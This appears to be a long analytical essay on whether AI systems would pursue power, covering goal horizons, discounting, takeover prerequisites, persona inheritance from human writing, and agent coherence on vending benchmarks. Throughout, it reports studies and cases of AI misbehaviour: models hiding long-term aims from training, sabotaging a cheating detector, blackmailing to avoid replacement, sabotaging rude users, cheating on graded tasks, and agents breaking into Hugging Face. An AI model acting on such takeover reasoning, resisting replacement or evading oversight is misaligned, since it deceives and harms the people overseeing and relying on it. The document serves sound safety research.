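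METR's task time horizon measures a model's ability, not how far into the future its goals reach. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time at jobs that take an expert ten hours, though it may need only one hour itself. A model could score highly without caring about anything that happens after the job.

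Goal horizon is easy to confuse with task length because writers use "time horizon" for both. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, use it for the future moment at which an agent judges outcomes against its objective, which is close to goal horizon. Chen and colleagues use "horizon" for the number of steps a task requires. Goal horizon can vary independently of task length and the system's memory. For example, a system that perfectly remembers last year's work might still aim only to finish today's task.

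### How much patience power takes

Suppose an agent can have a payoff now, or work toward power and get a payoff M times larger in T years. Its yearly discount factor, δ, works like γ in Turner and colleagues' formula for power, with each year of waiting multiplying the value of the later payoff by δ. Waiting is therefore worth it only if

M × δ^T > 1, which means δ > M^(−1/T)

The table shows the lowest δ at which an agent would wait for a payoff 100 times larger. In the last column, the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding and failure leaves the agent with nothing, so the average payoff is only ten times larger.

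| Years until the payoff | Minimum δ if success is certain | Minimum δ if success has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

An agent would spend 30 years on the attempt only if it discounted the payoff by no more than about 14% a year, even if success were certain. An agent that discounted it by 98% a year would still find a one-year route worthwhile. How much patience an agent needs therefore depends on how quickly it could gain power. The sceptics' premise that great power takes years of sustained effort comes from human careers, in which people wait for elections and for posts to open up. An AI system that could gain similar power in a few months would need hardly any patience.

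Nobody has shown that such a fast route exists. If Patel is right that power comes mostly from authority and trust, there may be no such route unless people give authority and trust to AI systems much faster than they give them to each other. An agent may also discount the future because it expects developers to replace it with a model that has other goals. If it thinks this has a 50% chance of happening each year, and power would be no use to it afterwards, its δ is at most 0.5. It would then wait up to about six and a half years for a guaranteed payoff a hundred times larger than what it could get now, but not ten.

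The formula assumes that an agent cares gradually less about outcomes further in the future. An agent might instead care fully about everything before a deadline and not at all about anything after it. If the deadline is Friday, the agent would not wait for a payoff next month, however large, but it would fully value the proceeds of a theft if they arrived on Thursday.

### Goals that are soon satisfied

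M depends on the agent's goal as well as on how much power it could get. Bostrom imagined an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the system is already 99% sure that it has succeeded, total power could raise this only to 100%, so M is about 1.01. Even if it could have that power within a year, it would need a δ above 0.99 for the attempt to be worthwhile. An attempt with a 2% chance of getting the paperclip destroyed would leave it worse off than doing nothing.

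A goal that requires very little can still last indefinitely. An agent told to keep a museum open needs only modest funds each year, but the museum could close in any future year, so the agent has some reason to guard against events decades away. To keep M small, a developer has to limit both how much a goal requires and how long it lasts.

### When an attempt to take power would be rational

Carlsmith lists what would have to be true before an AI system could rationally try to take over the world. He thinks the list also applies to milder kinds of power-seeking, such as resisting shutdown.

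Some of his prerequisites concern the agent's planning. The agent must be able to compare plans, and its actions in the case at hand must result from that planning. It must then behave consistently enough to carry the plan out, and the plans it considers must include ones for taking power.

To seek power, an agent must also care about causing some outcome in the world, and its goals must reach far enough into the future for it to gain power and then use it. A week-long plan to take over the world would not help an agent whose only goal is to fetch a coffee within five minutes.

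Finally, the agent must prefer its best plan for taking over to its best alternative. Carlsmith says this depends on how satisfied it would be with the alternative, how much it would value having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure. He imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make a paperclip. Conquering the world would make them slightly more sure of getting the paperclip, but if it takes a month of hard work away from home, they will stay with their family.

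Dislike of what taking over involves may matter a great deal for language models. In an experiment described in *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers inferred models' values from their choices between outcomes. The paper reports that models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power, and that larger models tended to be strongly against outcomes that would give it coercive power, though some of the more capable models were exceptions. These were stated choices, so they don't show what a model would do with a real opportunity.

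Carlsmith considers the goal horizon a weak point in the usual argument for AI takeover. Developers will want systems that can, for example, make money over the next year, which gives some reason to expect goals that reach that far. It gives much less reason to expect an AI to care about the whole future of the universe, as the argument often assumes. He also thinks the argument relies heavily on takeover being very easy. If it is easy, even a slight preference for power could be enough. If success is uncertain, the agent has to weigh what it would lose by failing and what it could get by other means.

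### How patient language models are

Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated models' patience with a standard psychological questionnaire that offers choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They compared the results with a hyperbolic curve often used for people, in which a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its immediate value. The value of k was about 0.013 for people and three to eight times lower for the models. At 0.013, $100 in a year is worth about $17 today, compared with about $41 at 0.004, which is near the impatient end of the models' range.

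Extrapolated to 30 years, these figures imply that a typical person would wait only for a payoff about 143 times larger than an immediate one, and the model for one 45 times larger. Yet some people spend 30 years working toward high office. Questions about sums under $100 and delays of up to about six months evidently don't measure human ambition, and they are unlikely to be a better guide to a model's long-range aims.

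*Utility Engineering* also reports that a hyperbolic curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices and fits larger models better than smaller ones, and interprets this as a sign that such models give considerable weight to the future. The shape alone doesn't show that, because a hyperbolic discounter with a high k gives the future little weight. Hyperbolic discounters also tend to abandon their plans. With a k of 0.004, an agent offered $50 in a year or $100 about 300 days after that would choose the $100, but once the year had passed, it would take the $50.

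Models may not have a stable level of patience. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers, including several that reason at length, didn't respond to delays and rewards in the regular way that discounting requires. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

### Goals within a training episode and beyond it

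The way developers train a model may reveal more than questionnaires do about how far ahead its goals reach. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is an episode in the ordinary sense, such as one game of chess. An incentivised episode is the period over which training directly penalises the model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts six months, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after training ends can change the weights.

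These periods can differ in length. Carlsmith describes experiments by David Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could either take a small reward each day or give a larger one to the next day's agent. If each day counts as an episode, an agent that cares only about its own episode should take the small reward. Agents trained with one common method did. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, learned to pass it up almost 90% of the time, even though the method was set to ignore future episodes. So developers can choose where each episode ends and still not be sure how far ahead training encourages a model to look.

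A model's goal could also reach beyond the incentivised episode. Suppose developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. A model that wants the most coins in ten minutes and one that wants the most coins ever might do equally well, so training could produce either. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for how their actions affect the world in a trillion years. Yet some people try to influence events that far ahead.

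### Why training might produce short-range aims

Rohin Shah, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thinks that ambitious long-range goals are possible but not what we should expect by default. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said developers won't run reinforcement learning on attempts that last a year, but might on ones that last "a week or a month at most". In a summary of the interview, the host, Wiblin, gives the current maximum as a week. Shah predicts that a model trained this way will learn to take any chance to get a high score by the end of the attempt, including by cheating. He thinks that wanting to take over the world would require goals that reach much further into the future.

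Some evidence supports the score-seeking half of this prediction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewarded a certain style of code while the company's leaders wanted the opposite style. The other copy's documents switched the two styles. If a model is trying to score well, each copy should write code in the style its documents said the grader rewarded.

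The later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones, while their responses to other authorities changed less. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues didn't measure how far ahead the model looked, and their test can't distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal. The second kind could have goals that reach far into the future.

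Even if Shah is right, an agent with short-range aims might still seize resources or control. A model that cares only about its score on Friday still has a reason to take whatever would raise that score by then. The agents that broke into Hugging Face may be an example, since they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an evaluation would score them. Shah's prediction does rule out an agent that sacrifices its score now for power next year.

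### Whether short training can lead to longer aims

Shah accepts that a model trained to deceive on short tasks might also deceive for longer-range ends, and doubts only that this is the most likely result. Two papers on generalisation look relevant, but both concern skill at reaching a goal that someone has set, not whether an agent would develop longer-range goals of its own. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, try to train agents on nearby goals so that they can also reach distant ones. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a method that lets language models keep improving their answers at ten times the length used in training.

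The LessWrong post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* asks whether models that want reward would want it only for the current episode. Human writing tends to refer to an AI by one name, as if every copy were the same individual, so a model might start out wanting reward for all the copies that share its weights. Training would tend to remove this wish if it lowered the model's score. For instance, developers might ask a model, in a separate scored episode, to confess to any cheating in its last task. A model that wanted to protect its chances of cheating in future would keep quiet and score lower on that episode.

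The post roughly estimates a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model in the near future would care only about the current episode, and a 45% chance that it would look further ahead. The 45% includes a 25% chance that the model would hide its longer-term aims to stop training from changing those aims. These numbers are judgements, and the post describes its own experimental evidence as weak. In that experiment, a model wrote a deliberately faulty prompt for a program meant to detect cheating, even though the program wouldn't be applied to the model's current episode. Researchers had trained this model to cheat, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary training produces.

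### Training on longer tasks

Shah's argument would weaken if developers trained models over much longer periods, and they are moving in that direction. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent whose developers gradually extended its time limits during reinforcement learning. *Tev* (2026), from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, introduces 1,170 training environments for agents meant to work for hours or days. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its long-running models may act on their own for weeks, but a model can run for longer in use than in any of its training episodes.

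Hours and days are still within the limit Shah assumed. Training on long tasks may also extend a model's goals less far into the future than the length of the tasks suggests. A single reward at the end of a long task gives a model little to learn from, so the method in *Tev* rewards progress at every step. A model trained this way might do well by attending mainly to the next bit of progress.

Carlsmith argues that even month-long training episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about anything beyond that month. He still thinks they make longer-term aims somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. He calls part of this a hazy intuition that he can't easily justify. The evidence so far shows that training tasks are getting longer, but it doesn't show that models' own aims are becoming longer-term.

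### Goals that people assign

A model doesn't need to acquire a long-range goal in training if someone gives it one afterwards. A company might, for example, want an AI system to maximise the company's profit over the next year. Carlsmith points out that training the system on many year-long attempts would take too long, and suggests that developers might instead build an agent from a trained model and let users set its goals.

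Developers could also score a model's current actions by how likely they seem to increase profit next year. That might give the model a long-range goal of its own, or only teach it to impress whoever does the scoring. Carlsmith adds that a person judging early signs of success may not notice harm that would appear three years later, so this method could instil a different long-range goal from the one intended.

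Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models can take a stated deadline into account. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

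Steering the small model's internal activity toward patience also more than tripled its relative odds of favouring the long-term option.

Choosing between two investments on paper is much easier than running a company, but the result still leaves the reply about assigned goals better supported than the other replies to Shah. That reply also conflicts least with his view, since he was discussing goals that an agent might pick up by accident in training. If an operator tells a capable agent to maximise a firm's profit over ten years, the agent doesn't have to develop a long goal horizon, because the operator has supplied one.

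## Whether language models inherit ambition from human writing

An AI agent told to maximise a firm's profit may also have aims that nobody chose. The language model inside it learned to write by predicting billions of human passages, some of them by ambitious generals, political candidates and company founders. If the model picked up their ambition along with their vocabulary, it might have something that keeps it working towards a goal as felt ambition does in people. The sceptics' premise that only felt ambition could sustain the effort of gaining power would then be harder to defend.

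### The evolution argument and the reply from imitation

Sceptics base their doubts on where the wish to dominate comes from. The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with LeCun that it comes from evolution, not intelligence. An essay on the website Human Progress quotes him as denying any law that "intelligent agents must turn into ruthless conquistadors". He jokes that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. The example is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to a footnote in the essay, women have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let other people tamper with their goals, which are two of the tendencies that instrumental convergence predicts.

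The essay mainly argues that AI systems undergo a different kind of selection from evolved creatures. Evolved creatures want to stay alive because natural selection favoured ancestors that survived and reproduced. People decide which AI systems to copy, as Heylighen also argues. The essay compares this to the domestication of animals, in which breeders favour friendliness and obedience. It replies to Dan Hendrycks, who thinks the race between AI developers already exposes their systems to natural selection. Pinker agrees with the essay that the situation would change if AI systems competed in a Darwinian contest without human supervision. According to the essay, this would most likely happen if a system escaped its developers and copied itself in the wild, as domestic animals go feral. The essay suggests banning AI that can replicate itself.

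The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh restated the argument in Arab News in autumn 2026. He writes that humans evolved under scarcity, competition and tribal pressure, so their intelligence is tied to drives that an artificial system need not have. He also suggests that very high intelligence might favour kindness, because the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest. But he says he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence, so this may be true partly by definition. And if intelligence doesn't bring a wish to conquer, it's hard to see why it should bring kindness.

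Language models didn't evolve, but they could still learn ambition from people, just as a child who grows up in Glasgow gets a Glaswegian accent whoever her ancestors were. Stuart Russell made this argument at a conference in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. He said that until about 2020 researchers tried to build systems that chose rational actions, then switched to training systems to imitate what people had written and said. He calls the results "imitation humans". The people who produced the text want to be rich, stay alive, win votes and gain power, and he expects systems that imitate them to acquire the same objectives.

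Russell moves too quickly from the training text to the finished system, because the conclusion depends on which of the many writers the system ends up resembling. A model needs some representation of ambition to predict what an ambitious person will write next, but it also needs one of contentment, because the text includes writing by people who turned down promotion and by people who never thought about it. If a model simply took on the aims of the average writer, it would have roughly the aims most people have, and few people want to rule the world.

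### How training turns many characters into one

The most developed account of this is Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which describes an assistant such as Claude as something like a character in a story that the model is writing. A persona is the character a language model acts out in its answers and actions.

The process begins in pretraining. It is easier to predict how a text will continue if you know who is writing it, so a model that gets good at prediction gets good at working out the writer. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that a pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named the journalist who wrote a recent article after being given only 143 words of it, although the article was newer than the model. Knowing a speaker's values also helps with prediction, because they tend to stay the same from one text to the next. After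 pretraining, the model can continue a tyrant's speech or a letter to a gardening magazine, but it has no character of its own.

Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. On the persona account, this training brings out and refines one of the characters the model can already play.

The developers' examples may show that the assistant is polite and knows a lot about spreadsheets, but they can't specify everything about it, so the model fills in the rest from what such characters are usually like. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie", a detail that presumably nobody trained it to include. The assistant might become ambitious in the same way, if the people it most resembles tend to be ambitious.

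Some evidence about a model's internal activity fits this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted, at several points during pretraining, patterns of this activity that correspond to character traits. Even patterns from early in pretraining strengthened the matching traits when added to the finished model. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and that later training mostly strengthens or weakens its traits. If so, a trait that developers have suppressed may remain in some form.

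Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. It also leaves open whether ambition is among the traits that models inherit from human writing, because a helpful assistant could as easily be modelled on a contented librarian as on an ambitious management consultant.

### A conqueror for an hour

Suppose a user asks a language model why conquerors so often carry on after they have won enough, and the model explains it well. Describing ambition like this takes knowledge, and a historian can have that knowledge about Napoleon without wanting to conquer Europe.

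A language model can voice ambition when it plays a role, as when it announces in a game that the neighbouring kingdoms will kneel. Microsoft's Copilot did this in February 2024, after a user wrote that he disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the law that required him to worship it. Copilot replied that it was his superior and his master, according to Understanding AI, and it threatened another user with torture and death. Microsoft blocked the prompt within days. The user had made up the name and the law, so Copilot was playing a part he had written for it.

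Models also express such wishes when asked more neutral questions. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models more often stated a wish to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and that more training on human feedback strengthened models' stated wish to avoid shutdown. Those models are several generations old. The models' choices in *Utility Engineering* were more mixed, with larger models tending to oppose coercive power. Both results show only what models say they want.

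A model that breaks a truce and takes a province during an hour-long task is acting on ambition within that task, and its actions would have real effects if its tools were real. Russell and the Human Progress essay disagree about whether an email assistant was doing the same when it resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid being replaced. Russell takes the blackmail as proof of a "very strong self-preservation instinct", while the essay treats it as a model continuing a story. The prompt contained heavy hints, including colleagues who mourned the assistant as if it were a friend about to die. The essay quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who points out that a model placed in a romance novel would write romance just as readily.

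Both explanations of the blackmail, as a performance and as an instinct, trace it to human writing. The essay accepts that the behaviour is a good reason not to give today's agents free access to people's email and bank accounts. If the blackmail was a performance, it should disappear when the dramatic cues are removed, whereas an instinct should also show up in mundane settings.

The fourth case is ambition across tasks. Suppose that the day after the game, the user opens a new session and asks for help with her accounts, and the model starts steering her money toward its own ends. Playing a conqueror can't cause this by itself. The game never changed the model's weights, and its text has left the context window, so nothing from the role carries over unless the scaffold saved notes. Training does change the weights, and the model uses the same weights for the accounts and the game. This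 kind of ambition matters most to a sceptic who wants to know whether an AI system would work toward power for years, and only training could have put it in the model.

### Experiments that change the stories

If models absorb traits from text, changing the text should change the traits. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers tested this directly by fine-tuning finished assistants, or training them further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were thousands of short stories in which one person asks another for advice. All the characters were human. In some stories, the helper gave good advice until the other person insulted him, then gave subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone.

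OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned sabotage from a training set of 6,000 stories, only 100 of which showed it. Researchers then had another model play the user in 720 conversations with the trained model, on topics that weren't in the stories, such as medical questions and home safety. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations where the user turned rude.

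Another experiment came closer to testing motivation. The helper in these stories always gave correct advice about spreadsheets and never said whether he liked them, but details in the narration, such as how his fingers moved on the keyboard, hinted at his attitude. The researchers then had the assistant, in this case Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, choose between pairs of tasks.

| Attitude of the helper in the stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
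|---|---|---|
| No stories | 36% | 38% |
| No attitude shown | 43% | 36% |
| Seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column matters because neither kind of task appeared in the stories. The model apparently inferred something like a preference for analytical work and adopted it. No character said what he preferred, so the model can't have been copying a phrase. If an assistant can pick up a preference for spreadsheets this way, it might also pick up a preference for being in charge, although the study didn't test this.

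The researchers also tested which characters influence the assistant most. They mixed stories about helpful, polite characters with stories about dismissive ones and gave each type a different pointless habit, so they could tell which type the assistant had learned from. When told not to do something, helpful characters talked about bees and dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. The researchers repeated the experiment with the habits swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn than the other.

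If an assistant inherits traits mainly from the characters it resembles, it should take little from a tyrant like Macbeth. It is much more like a courteous, well-informed, helpful person who would like to run the department, so it may inherit that person's ambition. This kind of ambition does well in organisations. The managers McClelland thought most likely to succeed wanted influence and kept themselves in check, and Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people gained no advantage at work.

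One result hints that the assistant's closest matches are people from selective universities. When the helpers in the stories differed only in their university, shown by a sweatshirt or a mug, the assistant adopted the habits of those from places like Yale and Cambridge in 49.6% of conversations, and of those from less selective universities in 21.7%. Graduates of selective universities may well be more ambitious than average, but the experiment didn't test whether the assistant also takes on their ambition.

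In another version, the characters argued about whether to put future generations or people alive today first. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time when the elite characters had argued for the future, and 21.1% when they had argued for the present. The fictional characters thus changed how much weight the model's answers gave the distant future, which bears on its goal horizon. But the model's choice of a future-focused charity rose from 16.3% to 69.2% even when the researchers assigned the universities at random, so some shifts may be side effects of training on the stories rather than the influence of characters the assistant resembles.

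### Changing what a model reads from the start

Human writing influences a language model mostly during pretraining, before fine-tuning, so Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) intervened at that stage in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a list of values they wanted the assistant to have, and had a language model use it to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the commented text was harmful and half was harmless. Their largest model had three billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes.

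Researchers compared models that saw the comments throughout pretraining with models that saw them only near the end, then gave both groups dilemmas in which an AI has a safe option and a risky one. In one, the AI discovers that a life-saving drug's trial results are fake and can report this or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. Seeing the comments throughout pretraining made the models choose the risky option less often, but seeing them only near the end made no difference. The gap between the two groups was about four percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one.

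The result suggests that values a model meets early in training are hard to replace later, as people who worry about inherited ambition would predict. It also suggests that developers could address the problem by adding comments to texts like Machiavelli's instead of removing them from the training data. Minder and colleagues trained another version that didn't learn from the harmful documents, and it was easier to trick into harmful answers than the models trained on the documents with comments. But the models had only three billion weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers also scored each dilemma by which option the model gave a higher probability, so they measured its preferences rather than its behavior.

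Traits that models pick up in training seem to spread further in some cases than in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. It suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks, but when nothing was grading it, it refused, like the ordinary version, to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. It complied only when it could see the grader and a prompt told it that it would be graded.

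An aim that comes from training might therefore be tied to a type of situation, making it more lasting than a temporary role but not always active. An agent could seek control whenever it thought it was in a contest and not seek it the rest of the time.

None of these experiments measured need for power. Psychologists measure it in managers by scoring the stories they write about pictures, and could score a model's stories the same way. But the method works on people because they don't choose which motives their stories reveal, while a model will write in any voice it is asked for. A model's score would be meaningful only if it stayed much the same across many prompts and predicted what the model did with real tools.

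### Power-seeking with no chance of success

Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that, contrary to the assumption so far, inherited ambition could be dangerous even if it didn't make an AI system good at getting power. Most accounts of AI takeover imagine a rational agent that wants power for some further purpose and waits until it has a plausible chance of success. Taylor thinks that the characters a model absorbs, together with reinforcement learning, could instead give it a tendency to seek power for no further purpose. The model might also be brilliant at tasks with a checkable answer, such as breaking into a computer, but poor at judging whether the break-in would help a larger plan.

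Suppose an agent values control ten times as much as what it gets from doing its job, and would lose everything if it tried to take control and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above one in ten. If the true chance is one in a thousand, an agent with good judgement keeps doing its job. An agent that thinks the chance is one in five will try, and one that simply likes seizing things may not work out the odds at all. Either could be skilled enough to shut down a hospital's computers early in an attempt that was almost certain to fail.

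If Taylor is right, AI systems could become dangerous before any of them is able to take over, so their refusal to attempt an impossible takeover would not protect anyone. This kind of harm also takes much less drive than a long climb to power. Even if sceptics are right that no AI system would keep up the effort for years, one could still leave a hospital without computers.

Taylor's argument, which he illustrates with scenarios, depends on two claims that have different amounts of support. The claim about uneven ability has a good deal, including the skill with which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the attack as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on human feedback, thinks current methods produce models that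 want high scores. According to Wiblin's summary of Christiano's lectures, the agents lacked a view of people as obstacles and "the ambition to fully take over".

There is much less evidence for the claim about inherited ambition. The agents in that attack seem to have got their aim mostly from training on scores, rather than from human writing about ambitious people. The story experiments show that assistants can pick up habits, tastes and opinions from characters, but nobody has yet observed one picking up a desire for power this way.

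### Whether a modest character holds

Developers train assistants to be helpful and unassuming, and there are reasons to think this does some good. The bee and crow examples suggest that a modest assistant picks up less from immodest characters. After training that rewarded cheating, Qi and colleagues' model still refused the same kinds of requests outside graded tasks.

A model trained to play a helpful character can still play the others it learned. In the story experiments, when the researchers instructed the trained assistant to be dismissive, it switched from the helpful characters' habit to the dismissive characters'. It had learned both habits and used the one that matched its current role. An operator who sets up an agent as a ruthless negotiator may also get any other traits the model associates with ruthless negotiators. Testing can miss this because the behavior may not appear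 under the conditions tested. The assistant that sabotaged rude users had a perfect record with polite ones, so a developer who was never rude to it would have found nothing wrong.

Training a model to act modestly may also not be enough to make it modest. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the benefits shrank when later training didn't connect the assistant to the character from pretraining.

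In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks safety depends less on removing drives like ambition than on what a system does when it has a chance to go rogue. An assistant with strange motives can be safe if it reliably rejects those chances, much as an honest person may envy the rich without stealing from them. On this view, some inherited ambition would be tolerable. Carlsmith admits that a system with long-term aims could look for a way to pursue them that its scruples don't rule out, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in systems smarter than people.

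Reinforcement learning could strengthen or weaken traits a model absorbed earlier in training, and developers are using more of it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during this training. Researchers could apply the method to a desire for influence once they have a test for it.

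## Keeping to one goal over a long task

An agent may have a long-term aim, whoever supplied it, and still get nowhere because its later work undoes its earlier work. Coherence means keeping actions consistent with one goal and plan across many steps. Chen and colleagues' definition allows the plan to develop as the agent learns, so a coherent agent may change its methods. It loses coherence if it contradicts itself, forgets earlier commitments or moves away from the goal without noticing. The sceptics' fourth premise, that only a felt want would keep an AI system at a long pursuit, depends a good deal on how well agents stay coherent.

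Neither a long context window nor a good memory guarantees coherence. Chen and colleagues treat the length of a task, the length of the context window and the system's memory as independent of each other. A scaffold can help a system with a short context window complete a long task by summarising the work as it goes, and a system can remember its users' preferences for years without ever attempting a long task. Coherence is also separate from skill. A simple stock-control program that reorders whatever runs low is perfectly coherent but has no other business skills, while a brilliant consultant may promise a client one thing and do another.

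Agents lose coherence in several ways. An agent may mistake the state of the world, for example by acting as if a delivery has arrived when it is still on the way. It may forget a commitment, such as a decision to stop ordering a product that nobody buys. It may keep repeating an action that has already failed. Or it may drift toward another goal. Only drift changes the agent's goal, but any of the other failures can end a long project.

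### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) described one of the first tests of whether AI agents can keep to one goal over a long task. They founded Andon Labs, which has AI agents run businesses to see what goes wrong. In the test, an agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, tell a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the takings. Each step was easy, but a run could last up to 2,000 messages. It ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs.

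Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who had not seen the task before and made one five-hour attempt. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that broke down.

Most of the breakdowns started when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later in the day. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead.

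Other models broke down differently. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. Gemini 1.5 Pro declared that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. Gemini 2.0 Flash also announced that it had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that its goods had arrived, and made some sales. These messages often have a despairing tone. Whether or not the tone reflected real despair, the agent usually stopped selling drinks after breaking down.

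Backlund and Petersson tested whether the models broke down because their context windows had filled. The scaffold showed each model at most 30,000 tokens of its history. They compared the average day this window filled with the average day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns.

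The correlation depends heavily on one model, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that full context windows don't cause the breakdowns. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days but took 111 days to fill its window. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. A full window may therefore contribute to the breakdowns, or models that do less each day may simply reach both points later. Better evidence for the conclusion is that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one, and that an agent can misread a delivery date without having forgotten anything.

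They also varied the daily fee. Heylighen argues that organisms have an inner drive because they die if they stop working, so one might expect an agent with no bills to work less. With the fee at zero, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. But a fee of $5 ended every run within 100 simulated days. With only five runs per setting and large differences between runs, the results are at most a hint that running costs keep an agent working.

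### From coherence to judgement

These models are now old, and the test has changed. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year with hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, and Epoch AI reports that even the top models make only a small fraction of that. Because the $63,000 is an estimate, it is a less reliable yardstick than a score people actually achieved.

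Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk at an engineering conference, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai second and GPT-5.5 third. To the surprise of Petersson's company, the newer Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and so did Anthropic's Fable. Petersson thinks Opus 4.8 did worse because Anthropic had removed a part of its training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, the score depends a good deal on commercial skill, and a low score doesn't show that a model lost track of what it was doing.

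A later test had three models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the estimate for a strong human strategy, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the estimate is for a machine without such rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. It may have forgotten the commitment or deliberately tricked its rivals, and the sales records could look the same in either case.

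Andon Labs' real businesses suggest that coherence has become less of an obstacle. Petersson says that the company's agent-run vending machines struggled at first, worked after about six months, and eventually seemed too easy a test, so the company moved on to a café in Stockholm. GPT-5.5 took over the café from Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran it for at least a month. It kept to its task but reasoned badly when the team asked it to justify the opening hours. It answered that they must be right because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never opened outside them.

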